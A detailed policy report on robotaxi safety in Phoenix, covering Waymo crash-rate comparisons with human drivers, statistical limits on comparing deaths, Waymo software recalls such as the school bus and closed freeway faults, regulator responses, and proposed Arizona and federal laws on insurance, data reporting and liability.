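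The human benchmarks differ widely in San Francisco, where Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS rate is 1.27. Underreporting explains only a small part of this difference. For the IIHS rate, Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's figure reflects the denser streets where most of its cars drive. As a result, IIHS found a 35 percent reduction in all crashes, and Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the truth for San Francisco, but the size of the difference is a good reason to trust the Phoenix result more than the San Francisco one.

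Waymo had 71 percent fewer injury crashes in Phoenix than human drivers would have had, or 58 percent fewer without the correction for crashes that human drivers don't report. The uncorrected figure understates the reduction, because Waymo has to report every alleged injury it learns about. But the correction relies on a national estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, and Phoenix drivers may report a larger or smaller share of theirs.

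Waymo doesn't count crashes in which its car touched nothing, because police databases don't count such vehicles either. Arizona's Family found a crash in Chandler that a Waymo may have caused without contact, which this rule would exclude. Waymo also leaves out cars parked in legal spaces. Both choices match the data on human drivers, but the first omits any crashes that Waymos cause among other drivers.

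Waymo's data from 271.3 million miles in five cities fill some gaps in the IIHS table. Waymo had nine crashes that injured cyclists, against 65 in the human benchmark, so the three cyclist crashes in the IIHS data were probably bad luck. It had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93. The biggest difference was at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against 404. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. It had 88 of these against 169, or 48 percent fewer.

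### Comparing crashes without mileage

Since most companies don't publish mileage, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, rather than how often they crash. This needs only the federal reports, so it can include every company. Jang used an AI model to sort the companies' written accounts of 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 by type, then compared them with a national sample of police-reported human crashes.

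The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23 to 46 percent as large for automated cars as for human drivers, depending on how strictly Jang defined a serious crash. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 19 to 56 percent as large. In rear-end crashes that caused injuries, an airbag deployment or a tow, the automated car was the one behind about once for every eight times it was in front.

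These results can't show whether the cars crash less, because they compare only the share of crashes of each type. Suppose 10 of every 100 human crashes involve a turn across traffic, and a robotaxi fleet has 50 crashes, 2 of them of that kind. The fleet's share is 4 percent, which is 40 percent of the human share. A fleet with 500 crashes over the same distance, 20 of them involving such a turn, would get the same result despite crashing ten times as often. But the pattern agrees with the rate studies, which found some of the largest reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

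Jang's checks also showed that the AI model's readings tended to follow the companies' framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle, but the model's reading matched those records in only seven. Jang therefore used the contact records instead of the model's readings for the rear-end result.

Counting every tow as a sign of a serious crash would also make robotaxis look less safe than they are. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, while the other party's vehicle needed one in 159. The gap exists because companies send a truck whenever an automated car can't go on by itself, perhaps after a bump has knocked a sensor out of line, not because automated cars are more fragile.

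Empty cars had a bigger effect here than in the Phoenix test above. They explained about 42 percent of the gap in how often crashes caused injuries. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 44 percent of those where the automated car was occupied, 14 percent of those where it was empty, and 66 percent of human drivers' crashes. Applying this effect to Phoenix would lower the injury reduction IIHS found from 81 percent to about 71 percent.

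### Why deaths are still hard to compare

Americans average roughly one road death per 100 million miles, so a robotaxi fleet can drive a very long way without a death just by luck. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of no deaths in N hundred million miles would be e^(−N), which is 37 percent after 100 million miles.

The fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show, at the usual 95 percent confidence, that it is safer than human drivers. At the human rate, three deaths would be expected over that distance, and the chance of having none is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. Each death would increase the mileage required.

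| Deaths in the fleet's record | Miles needed to show a lower rate than one per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

Waymo passed 300 million miles nationally in October 2026, which would only just be enough to show a lower death rate than human drivers if there had been no deaths. The motorcyclist's death in Tempe counts regardless of blame, because the human figure also includes deaths that the driver couldn't have prevented. With that one death, Waymo would need about another 170 million miles without a second, which would take nearly a year and a half at its recent pace of roughly 10 million miles a month.

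Reaching 474 million miles in Phoenix alone would take far longer, more than ten years at the current pace. At the average human rate, we would expect 0.92 deaths over 92.1 million miles, and there has been at least one. That is not evidence that Waymo is as dangerous as human drivers, because a much safer fleet could easily have one death too.

Even these distances would be enough only if the fleet were much safer than human drivers. If its true death rate were half the human rate, the fleet would need to drive about 2 billion miles to have a good chance of proving any advantage. If its death rate were only 20 percent lower, it would need about 14 billion miles.

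The choice of benchmark also matters a lot. The rate of one per 100 million miles counts each death once, but Waymo's record counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in the four cities, or 2.2 per 100 million. Against that rate, a fleet with one fatal crash would need only 215 million miles to show that it was safer, and Waymo has driven more than that.

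Nearly 20 percent of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did. Many crash deaths happen on fast roads, so a fleet that mostly stayed off them would do well on this measure even if it drove no better than people. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low.

Serious injuries are the best substitute for deaths as a measure of safety for now. Waymo has had one serious crash in Phoenix, where human drivers would be expected to have had nine or ten. If Waymo's cars crashed at the human rate, the chance of so few would be less than one in a thousand. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler and simulated its own car in them. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.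 These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurately Waymo modeled what the other driver would have done.

### What about the other companies?

Waymo is the only company whose crash rate per mile outsiders can calculate. From 2021 to 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving the remaining companies combined, but it could not calculate a rate for any of them.

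Cruise's cars were driving without a person in 41 of the 50 crashes, and only one of those was in Phoenix. Teoh's team thought that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in nine of the 41 (22 percent), compared with 16 percent for Waymo. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be due to chance, and these percentages don't measure how often each company's cars crashed.

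Tesla's fleet was too new for the study. It had driven about 380,000 miles without a supervisor by late July 2026, according to Electrek. Human drivers would have had one or two police-reportable crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one in five chance of having none, so a crash-free record would not prove that Tesla's fleet was safer.

The federal records also contain mistakes. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported supervised Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, and NHTSA is working with them to correct these reports. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh's team read had some text redacted, and a few were redacted entirely.

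If Tesla starts its planned service in Phoenix, the federal reports will list its crashes there. But they won't show whether the service is safer than Waymo or a human driver unless Tesla also publishes how many miles its taxis drive.

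## What faults have the cars shown, and which regulator acted?

Waymo's cars have hit a towed pickup truck and a utility pole in Phoenix, driven past stopped school buses in other cities, and entered closed freeways in Arizona and California. Waymo recalled its software for each of these faults through NHTSA. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles also barred the cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix as well, and hadn't restarted them by November 30. There is no public report of an Arizona agency acting on any of the faults.

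### How a recall works when the fix is software

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and don't need federal approval before putting them on the road. NHTSA looks for problems afterward. No federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives, but NHTSA can act if a car that meets every standard has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk.

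NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which investigators gather reports and send the company questions. If they still suspect a defect, they begin a deeper engineering analysis, which can include tests. NHTSA can then press for a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order one, and the company can contest the order in court. Few cases get that far. A company that concludes on its own that its product has a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, and that report starts the recall.

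In May 2025, Waymo's Safety Board, an internal committee, decided to recall 1,212 cars over collisions with chains and gates. NHTSA had opened a preliminary evaluation on May 13, 2024, after reports that Waymo's cars had hit stationary objects. Ten days later it sent questions about seven collisions with chains or gates, the earliest from December 2022. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company was already working on the problem, and it told NHTSA about nine more such collisions. Nobody was hurt in any of the 16. By December 26, 2024, all of Waymo's driverless cars had new software, which the company says made these collisions much less likely.

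The recall came more than four months after the repair. The five-day limit didn't prevent this, because it starts only when the company itself decides there is a defect.

In most car recalls, owners get a letter asking them to take the car to a dealer, and many never go. Waymo owns all the cars it recalls, so it has no owners to notify and can send the new software to the whole fleet. For Waymo, a recall mostly creates a public record of the fault and a duty to report on the repair.

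NHTSA's replies to Waymo show how limited its role can be. In its letter about the towed pickup, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), NHTSA acknowledged the recall, asked for details missing from Waymo's report and reminded the company to file progress reports. It also noted that a manufacturer can't sell vehicles with a known defect until it has repaired them, a rule that matters less to Waymo because it keeps its cars. NHTSA did not certify that the new software drives safely. If a fix seems to have failed, NHTSA can investigate again.

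A recall doesn't determine who pays for a crash. The company must fix the defect for free, but recall law doesn't compensate people the defect has already injured, so they still have to bring a claim. A recall report helps by identifying the software version and showing when the company learned of the problem, but it isn't proof by itself. In a product liability case, section 12-686 of Arizona's statutes generally bars using a later design change as direct evidence of a defect.

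### The towed pickup and the utility pole

Waymo's first recall followed two collisions in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was driving straight in a center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo came up from behind in that lane and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low speed and hurt no one, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

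The software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. A towed vehicle normally follows in line behind the truck, but this one's trailing wheels pointed to one side, so it kept traveling at an angle. Both Waymos made the mistake because they ran the same software, and insurers worry about shared faults like this.

Waymo told NHTSA about the collisions on December 15 and began updating its cars on December 20. All 444 had the new software by January 12, 2024. Waymo's analysis rated the collisions low in severity and the situation extremely rare, but its Safety Board decided on February 7 to issue a recall. The last of Waymo's five discussions with NHTSA took place the same day, and NHTSA probably pushed for the recall. The company reported the recall on February 13, 64 days after the collisions and 32 days after it finished the repair.

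On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo was driving through a Phoenix alley to pick up a passenger when it pulled over and hit a wooden pole at 8 mph. The poles lining the alley stood at road level instead of behind a curb (Wessling, 2024, *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*). The car was damaged, but nobody was hurt.

For the fault to cause a crash, four things had to be true at once, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024):

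- The pole stood within the road, and Waymo's map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The software gave the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how bad it would be to hit it.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, as when pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The car could detect a pole and still drive into it. Waymo changed the software's response to poles and added hard edges to the map around them. All 672 cars had both changes by June 6. Waymo filed the recall on June 10, 20 days after the crash.

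### School buses and flooded roads

A Waymo software update dated August 20, 2025 introduced a fault when it changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

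Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the earliest known case of the school bus fault to September 22, about a week after the software release reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 cars between November 5 and 17. By then, police had issued 12 tickets linked to the fault, but it had caused no collisions. Waymo filed the recall in December, after its Safety Board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

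The documented cases were in Atlanta and Austin, but the Phoenix cars were part of the same fleet, so the fault might instead have first come to light in an incident involving a child in Mesa or Tempe.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 cars to investigate whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the recall fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

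That is worrying, but the fix may still have had some effect. The 12 tickets came over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week, and NHTSA opened its query nearly 51 weeks after the repair. If 20 incidents had occurred in those 51 weeks, they would make up most of the total, but the weekly rate would have fallen to 0.4. The fleet also grew, which would tend to produce more incidents. Still, even a few cases need explaining, because Waymo said the software would no longer put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. The later cases could also have a different cause.

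NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating the Waymo that hit a child near a Santa Monica school in January 2026. None of Waymo's recalls so far concerns that crash.

Flooding is a more obvious hazard in Phoenix, where summer storms can cover a street within minutes. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might have been too deep to cross, and it slowed down but kept going. Many of Phoenix's main streets have limits of 40 mph or higher.

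Waymo restricted its cars the same day. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The recall covered 3,791 cars. In effect, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (the conditions in which the cars are allowed to drive) instead of making the cars stop for the water. Waymo was still developing a final fix in May, and it isn't clear whether it has installed one since.

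### Phoenix's closed freeways

The early cases of the fault that later took Waymo off the freeways also happened in Phoenix. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned freeway construction zone. On April 19, five more cars did the same. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) doesn't name the freeways. Both dates fell on weekends, when ADOT, which runs the region's freeways, schedules many of its closures.

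Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on getting its cars to recognize closures, then lifted the restrictions. On May 18, seven of its cars drove between the cones marking a closure and into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars.

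The fix was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones, prioritize them over other hazards, and slow down if they might be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

The federal process didn't require NHTSA to approve Waymo's software fix before the cars returned to freeways, though the two may have discussed it privately. Waymo began installing the software on June 16. The next day, NHTSA wrote in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) that the remedy was still in development. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on June 25 and described the finished fix in an updated filing on July 2.

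Waymo's cars seem to have returned to freeways before public rides did. KFYI's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported on July 30 that public freeway rides were coming back in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

### The November 2026 suspension

The fix didn't last. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9, according to Rivers. There were no collisions or injuries. It isn't clear whether any of the 11 incidents happened in Phoenix.

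Two incidents in California led to the ban there. On November 5, three Waymos entered a closed part of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo came up behind Highway Patrol officers who were driving slowly on Interstate 280 to hold back traffic. It tried to pass them and briefly moved onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Video of the encounter spread widely.

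California's DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on November 11, and the order became public on November 17, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department had concluded that Waymo's earlier corrections hadn't stopped its cars from entering construction zones. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV hasn't given a date for a decision.

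California's order does not apply in Arizona, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami and Austin. It did so to evaluate its performance, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Rides on surface streets continue, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

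Waymo acted more slowly in the fall than in the spring. In May it restricted freeway driving a day after the Bay Area incidents. But on November 9 some of its cars were still on freeways, more than a month after the earliest fall incidents and four days after the one on Route 101. The company called the California cases largely isolated.

On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One is for the closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no software fix for that yet, so the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

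The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but apparently failed to stay stopped after something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating its software on November 6.

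A Waymo crossed police tape in Phoenix two weeks after that update, but accounts of the incident differ too much to show that the update failed.

By November 30, the cars were still off the freeways and the recall had no final remedy. Neither ADOT nor the Arizona Department of Public Safety, whose troopers patrol the freeways, has announced any action. Waymo had stopped the rides that ADOT might have wanted to restrict by the time the California order became public, but it had not yet stopped them in October.

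### Did the system work, or did Phoenix rely on others?

The table shows how long each fault took to fix and to reach a recall, counting from the earliest known incident.

| Fault | Cars | Time to fix every car | Time to recall | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles towed at an angle | 444 | 32 days | 64 days | Fix installed |
| Poles in the road | 672 | 16 days | 20 days | Fix installed |
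| Chains and gates | 1,212 | About 25 months | About 29 months | Fix installed |
| Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 56 days | 79 days | NHTSA is investigating whether the fix worked |
| Flooded fast roads | 3,791 | Restricted the same day | 11 days | Unclear whether there is a final fix |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 79 days | 62 days | Cars entered closed lanes again from October |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No fix yet | Up to 49 days | Cars off freeways |
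| Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | Finished November 6 | Not public | Fix installed |

The number of cars recalled has risen mainly because the fleet grew. The number of recalls isn't a good measure of safety either. Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet after one car hit a pole at 8 mph, whereas a human driver who did the same would probably just get the bumper repaired.

There is a good case that the system worked. The pickup, the pole, and the chains and gates led to collisions but no injuries, and Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the closed freeway lanes. Waymo found the cause of most of these faults within weeks and could then correct every car, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. Phoenix also benefits from faults found elsewhere, since its cars got the school bus fix without anyone in Phoenix asking for it.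 On surface streets, Waymo's cars have a much better crash record than human drivers.

This case is strongest for odd, narrow faults like the towed pickup, and weaker for school buses and closed freeways, where Waymo declared a problem fixed and similar incidents followed. *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards* (Madden, 2026) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the company had "already incorporated many changes to our software". Waymo has filed four more recalls since then. The lack of injuries is also a less reliable guide to the freeway faults, because a car that enters a closed lane at speed may meet a road crew, and 11 entries without a collision are too few to show that the next one would be harmless.

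The events of April are the best test of whether Phoenix depends on others to act, because the fault appeared there before the Bay Area. Six cars drove into closed freeways that ADOT probably managed. Waymo decided on its own to restrict freeway driving and when to lift the restrictions. The recall came only after seven more cars had entered construction zones in California. Arizona had no permit that it could amend, and ADOT's procedure for restricting a car depends on the car's "mechanical condition".

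California's DMV wasn't quick to act either. It could have restricted Waymo's permit in May, but it let the company pause voluntarily and intervened only when the problem returned. Its power to restrict the permit made a difference in November, when Waymo responded more slowly.

I think both readings are partly right. The recalls have mostly kept low-speed, unusual faults from recurring, as Phoenix residents would want. But Phoenix had almost no part in those decisions, and it benefited from California's order only because Waymo chose to apply it more widely. California would have no reason to act on a fault that appeared only in Phoenix, such as misreading the reversible lanes on 7th Avenue, so Waymo and NHTSA would have to notice and stop it.

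Once Waymo considers its new software ready, it can resume carrying passengers on Phoenix's freeways without asking Arizona, but in California it will have to convince the DMV first.

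## Which proposed laws would close the gaps?

No known bill from the Arizona Legislature or Congress in 2025 or 2026 would settle who owes damages when a driverless taxi injures someone. Arizona's Senate Bill 1417 would have closed several other gaps, including the lack of state mileage data and the low insurance minimum for empty cars, but it almost certainly died when the legislature adjourned on June 13, 2026. The main federal bill on robotaxis could stop states from passing laws like SB 1417. It seems not to have advanced since a House subcommittee narrowly approved it in February.

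### Senate Bill 1417: approval and tests

Republican Senator Shawnna Bolick introduced *SB 1417* in the Arizona State Senate in January 2026. The bill would have taken effect at the start of 2027, with no transition period for companies already operating.

ADOT would have had to approve each company's operational design domain and service area. Applications would have included maps, top speeds, limits for dust storms and bright sunlight, and an explanation of how the cars handle left turns across traffic. Waymo would have needed approval to add 55 square miles of the East Valley in 2026.

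The bill's approval criteria are mostly a list of things the company must describe. ADOT would check that a company had documented its restrictions around school zones and construction areas, but the bill sets no minimum performance standard for approval.

The bill also gives ADOT no clear power to withdraw an approval. The "safe mechanical condition" procedure would remain almost the only way to restrict a car for safety reasons. If the bill had been in force in April 2026, when six Waymos drove onto closed Phoenix freeways, ADOT could have sought a penalty for each entry, provided the approved conditions excluded closed roads. But to keep the cars off freeways, it would still have had to argue that a software fault is a mechanical one.

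The bill is unclear about software updates. One section requires ADOT's approval for each material change, "including software updates", while another requires only notice within ten days of the update. If the first applied, a company with a fix for a dangerous fault might have to wait for ADOT's approval before installing it.

Driverless cars would also have to pass tests that ADOT would design. The bill lists four subjects:

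- detecting motorcycles in low light or when something partly hides them
- responding to an oncoming motorcycle during a left turn
- overtaking and sharing a lane with bicycles
- detecting pedestrians at crosswalks, alleys and driveways

Under the proposal, a company would have to publish test results reviewed by an independent assessor before expanding its service area. These would be Arizona's first tests of how the cars drive. The four listed tests don't cover the circumstances of two deaths in Tempe, though ADOT could add more tests. Elaine Herzberg was crossing away from any crosswalk when an Uber test car killed her in 2018, and the motorcyclist who died in 2025 came up behind a Waymo that was slowing to turn.

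### Insurance, reports and recordings

The bill would require a company to carry at least $5 million of liability cover per occurrence, or prove that it could pay that much, whether or not the car has a passenger or a booking. If an empty taxi caused a pedestrian a $400,000 injury, the full amount would be covered instead of perhaps $25,000. The increase wouldn't help a passenger hurt by a driver who flees. The bill also doesn't define "occurrence", so an insurer could argue that 50 crashes from one software fault share a single $5 million limit.

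Every quarter, the company would report its Arizona miles, collisions, near misses and relevant software changes to ADOT and the state police agency, DPS. Officials could then calculate a crash rate without relying on voluntary figures. The bill doesn't require separate totals for freeways or empty cars, and it leaves the two agencies to agree on rules for publishing the data.

The near-miss count would be harder to use. The bill defines a near miss partly by post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, and anything under two seconds can count. A car at 30 mph covers 88 feet in two seconds, so a pedestrian who clears the lane while a Waymo is 80 feet away could count as a near miss. Such crossings are common on busy streets, and nobody collects the same figure for human drivers.

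The cars would have to record enough data to reconstruct the 30 seconds before and after a collision or near miss. Companies would have to keep collision data for at least 12 months, or until any investigation or lawsuit ended, if that took longer. ADOT, DPS and "any other authorized agencies" could get the data on request. That would probably include city police, who have struggled to get footage from Waymo. But the bill doesn't say whether the records include video.

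An injured person would still have to use a subpoena or the disclosure process in a lawsuit to get the recording. Someone who first called a lawyer in the fourteenth month would still have time to sue, but the company might already have deleted the recording.

### Who would get the ticket, and what a violation would cost

Current law treats the software as the driver for traffic purposes. The bill would instead treat the manufacturer or operator named in ADOT's registry as the driver, so a police officer could no longer conclude that there was no one to cite.

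The change applies only to "assessing compliance with applicable traffic or motor vehicle laws", so it doesn't decide who pays damages. It would still help some injured people, because a company whose car ran a red light and hit someone could hardly blame the software. It would not help someone hurt by a car that broke no traffic law.

A company that violated the chapter would face a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each day of a violation would count separately. A quarterly report 30 days late could cost up to $750,000. The penalty wouldn't depend on the car's mechanical condition, as ADOT's current procedure does. The money would go into a state fund for testing, audits and training, not to anyone the cars had hurt, and ADOT could spend it only if the legislature appropriated it.

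The bill would also let cities regulate where the cars wait and park, and how construction detours affect them. But it wouldn't amend section 28-9706, which bars cities from imposing any "requirement" on the cars, so a company could challenge the first city that tried to regulate them.

### How far the Arizona bills went

FastDemocracy's *SB 1417* shows that the bill was assigned to two committees on January 27 and had its second reading the next day, with no votes listed. BillTrack50 lists the same last action. Both records date from early in the session, but there seems to be no record of a later hearing or vote.

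The legislature passed 415 of the 2,031 bills posted before it adjourned, according to Love's *State Legislative Update* (2026), a presentation to the State Transportation Board. The Intermodal Association of North America, a freight trade group, lists other unpassed Arizona bills from the session as having "died upon adjournment". A senator would therefore have to reintroduce SB 1417 in 2027.

The bill got no hearing, so nobody had to testify for or against it, and Waymo's position on it isn't public. The bill's text suggests that motorcyclists' safety was one of the main concerns. Norman had argued for light rules the year before, and that argument would count against a bill that required so many new ones.

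The Arizona State Senate's *SB 1466* (2025), a bill from Democratic Senator Flavio Bravo, would have ended Waymo's business in Phoenix. It would have limited autonomous vehicles to Level 3 and banned them from carrying passengers except for personal or non-revenue use, so a company couldn't have sold rides even with an employee at the wheel. Deliveries would have required a "human safety operator", a licensed person inside the car who could watch its performance at all times and take over or shut it off.

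SB 1466 would put someone at the scene who could speak to police and help an injured person, but it is a poor answer to the safety problem. Uber's car had a safety driver when it killed Herzberg, and paid human drivers in Phoenix would probably have more crashes than the taxis they replaced. The bill would also have kept the software as the legal driver whenever it was engaged. PRIA's *SB 1466*, from a bill-tracking service, lists the bill's status only as "Introduced", and the 2021 act the bill would have rewritten is still in force.

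### What Congress is considering

| Proposal | Effect on robotaxis | Last reported progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) | A federal safety standard, limits on state law and a national crash database | House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 in February |
| BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) | Little, because its driverless rules cover commercial vehicles such as trucks | House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May |
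| AV Emergency Response Coordination Act | National standards to keep the cars from obstructing first responders | Introduced in July |
| Senate bill on trucks and passenger cars | Not yet public | Senate committee was reportedly drafting it in June |

The SELF DRIVE Act, from Republican Representative Bob Latta, matters most for Phoenix. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*, it would override state and local rules that fully or partly prohibit driverless cars if the manufacturer has developed a safety case, a documented argument that its cars are safe. Arizona has few rules to override, but the bill could prevent it from adding more. Waymo could argue that requiring ADOT approval under a new SB 1417 was a partial prohibition, and it might say the same of a freeway restriction like the one California imposed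 in November 2026.

The bill would also turn the federal crash reporting order into a permanent national database and bar states from requiring duplicate reports. The Eno Center describes it as a database of crashes and doesn't mention mileage. If the database left out mileage, Arizona could argue that its own mileage rule didn't require duplicate reports, but a company might still challenge the rule.

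Supporters want one set of rules nationwide. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that the bill would also let companies build cars without steering wheels, and that an industry group representing Waymo has pushed for the bill against union resistance. Democratic Representative Debbie Dingell withdrew as a sponsor and voted no, though Smart Cities Dive quotes her as expecting an eventual bipartisan law. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had warned the subcommittee in January that some of the auto bills before it would wipe out state and local consumer laws (Brooks, 2026, *Center for Auto Safety testimony for Energy and Commerce*).

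The Senate Commerce Committee heard from Waymo, Tesla, an industry association and a law professor on February 4, 2026. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, argued that a "patchwork" of state laws had slowed adoption, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz*. Democratic Senator Ed Markey pressed the companies to be more open and asked about remote workers overseas. In March, he released a report calling for federal safety benchmarks for remote operations.

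According to Madden, law professor Bryant Walker Smith said that "the companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers." If Congress wrote that into civil law as well as traffic law, an injured person would have a legal driver to sue.

None of the 2026 federal proposals appears to do this, or to restrict arbitration clauses like Waymo's. The SELF DRIVE Act could still affect lawsuits. Under existing federal law, meeting a vehicle safety standard doesn't exempt a company from ordinary liability, but the US Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that a federal standard can block a state claim that conflicts with it. A company relying on an approved standard would probably try that defense.

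The House passed a SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but its Senate counterpart never got a floor vote, partly because trial lawyers objected to binding arbitration. Senators led by Dianne Feinstein also objected, among other things, to the bill's limits on state law. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, still blames lawyers who profit from crashes for holding up safer cars. Lawyers have a financial interest, but arbitration also keeps evidence of software faults from other injured people, so their objection deserves an answer.

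The committee version of the BUILD America 250 Act shows what both parties might accept. Makers of driverless trucks would have to demonstrate that their vehicles were at least as safe as human-driven ones, and remote staff would have to be in the United States (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). Neither requirement would apply to robotaxis, but the bill would also order a study of whether current federal crash reporting is good enough for public safety.

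House leaders hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to that highway package. Cruz wants driverless car rules in it, while the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, wants a separate bill. In September Congress instead extended existing funding until December 11, delaying the package until at least winter, according to Kimble (2026) of the Wisconsin Transportation Builders Association. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then dies.

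### Should the operator always pay?

Lawmakers could adopt strict operator liability, which would make the company that runs a driverless taxi pay for harm the car causes, even if nobody was careless and the car had no defect. An injured person wouldn't need an expert to search the software for a flaw. The company could spread the cost over millions of rides, and the cost should be modest if its cars rarely hurt anyone.

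The difficulty is defining which harms the car caused. A law that covered every crash involving a robotaxi would make Waymo liable even for the one at 20th Street and Van Buren, where its cars were standing still. Limiting the law to crashes caused by the robotaxi's mistakes would bring back much of the argument about fault. Companies could also raise Ryan Abbott's objection that strict liability discourages the development of safer machines.

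A compromise would be to presume that the robotaxi was at fault and let the company use its recordings to show otherwise. This would put the burden of proof on the company, which holds the data. Waymo could easily have cleared itself at Van Buren under this rule.

Arizona's legislators also can't adopt a version of workers' compensation for robotaxis. Workers' compensation makes employers pay regardless of fault but limits what they pay, and the state constitution bans damage caps.

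### Higher insurance minimums

A higher minimum would mainly help people hurt by a small company's cars, since Waymo could pay most claims out of its own money.

The main objection is cost. An established company can get $5 million of cover more easily than a new one with no claims record, so the rule could protect Waymo from competitors. Companies could also object that a car with a better safety record shouldn't need 200 times the cover of an ordinary driver, who needs only $25,000 for one injured person. But the minimum for ordinary drivers is low partly because many people couldn't afford more, and that reason applies less to a commercial fleet.

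Even a $1 million insurance minimum would fix the worst of the problem if it applied whenever the car was on the road. Lawmakers would also have to raise the uninsured-motorist minimum, which they cut in 2024, to cover passengers injured by hit-and-run drivers.

### Mandatory mileage reports

Missing mileage data is the easiest gap to fill, since every company already knows how far its cars drive. A state rule requiring companies to report mileage would also cover newcomers such as Tesla, which may not publish theirs. The main objection is that reporting would add to companies' work, which NHTSA also said when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and others asked for better federal data.

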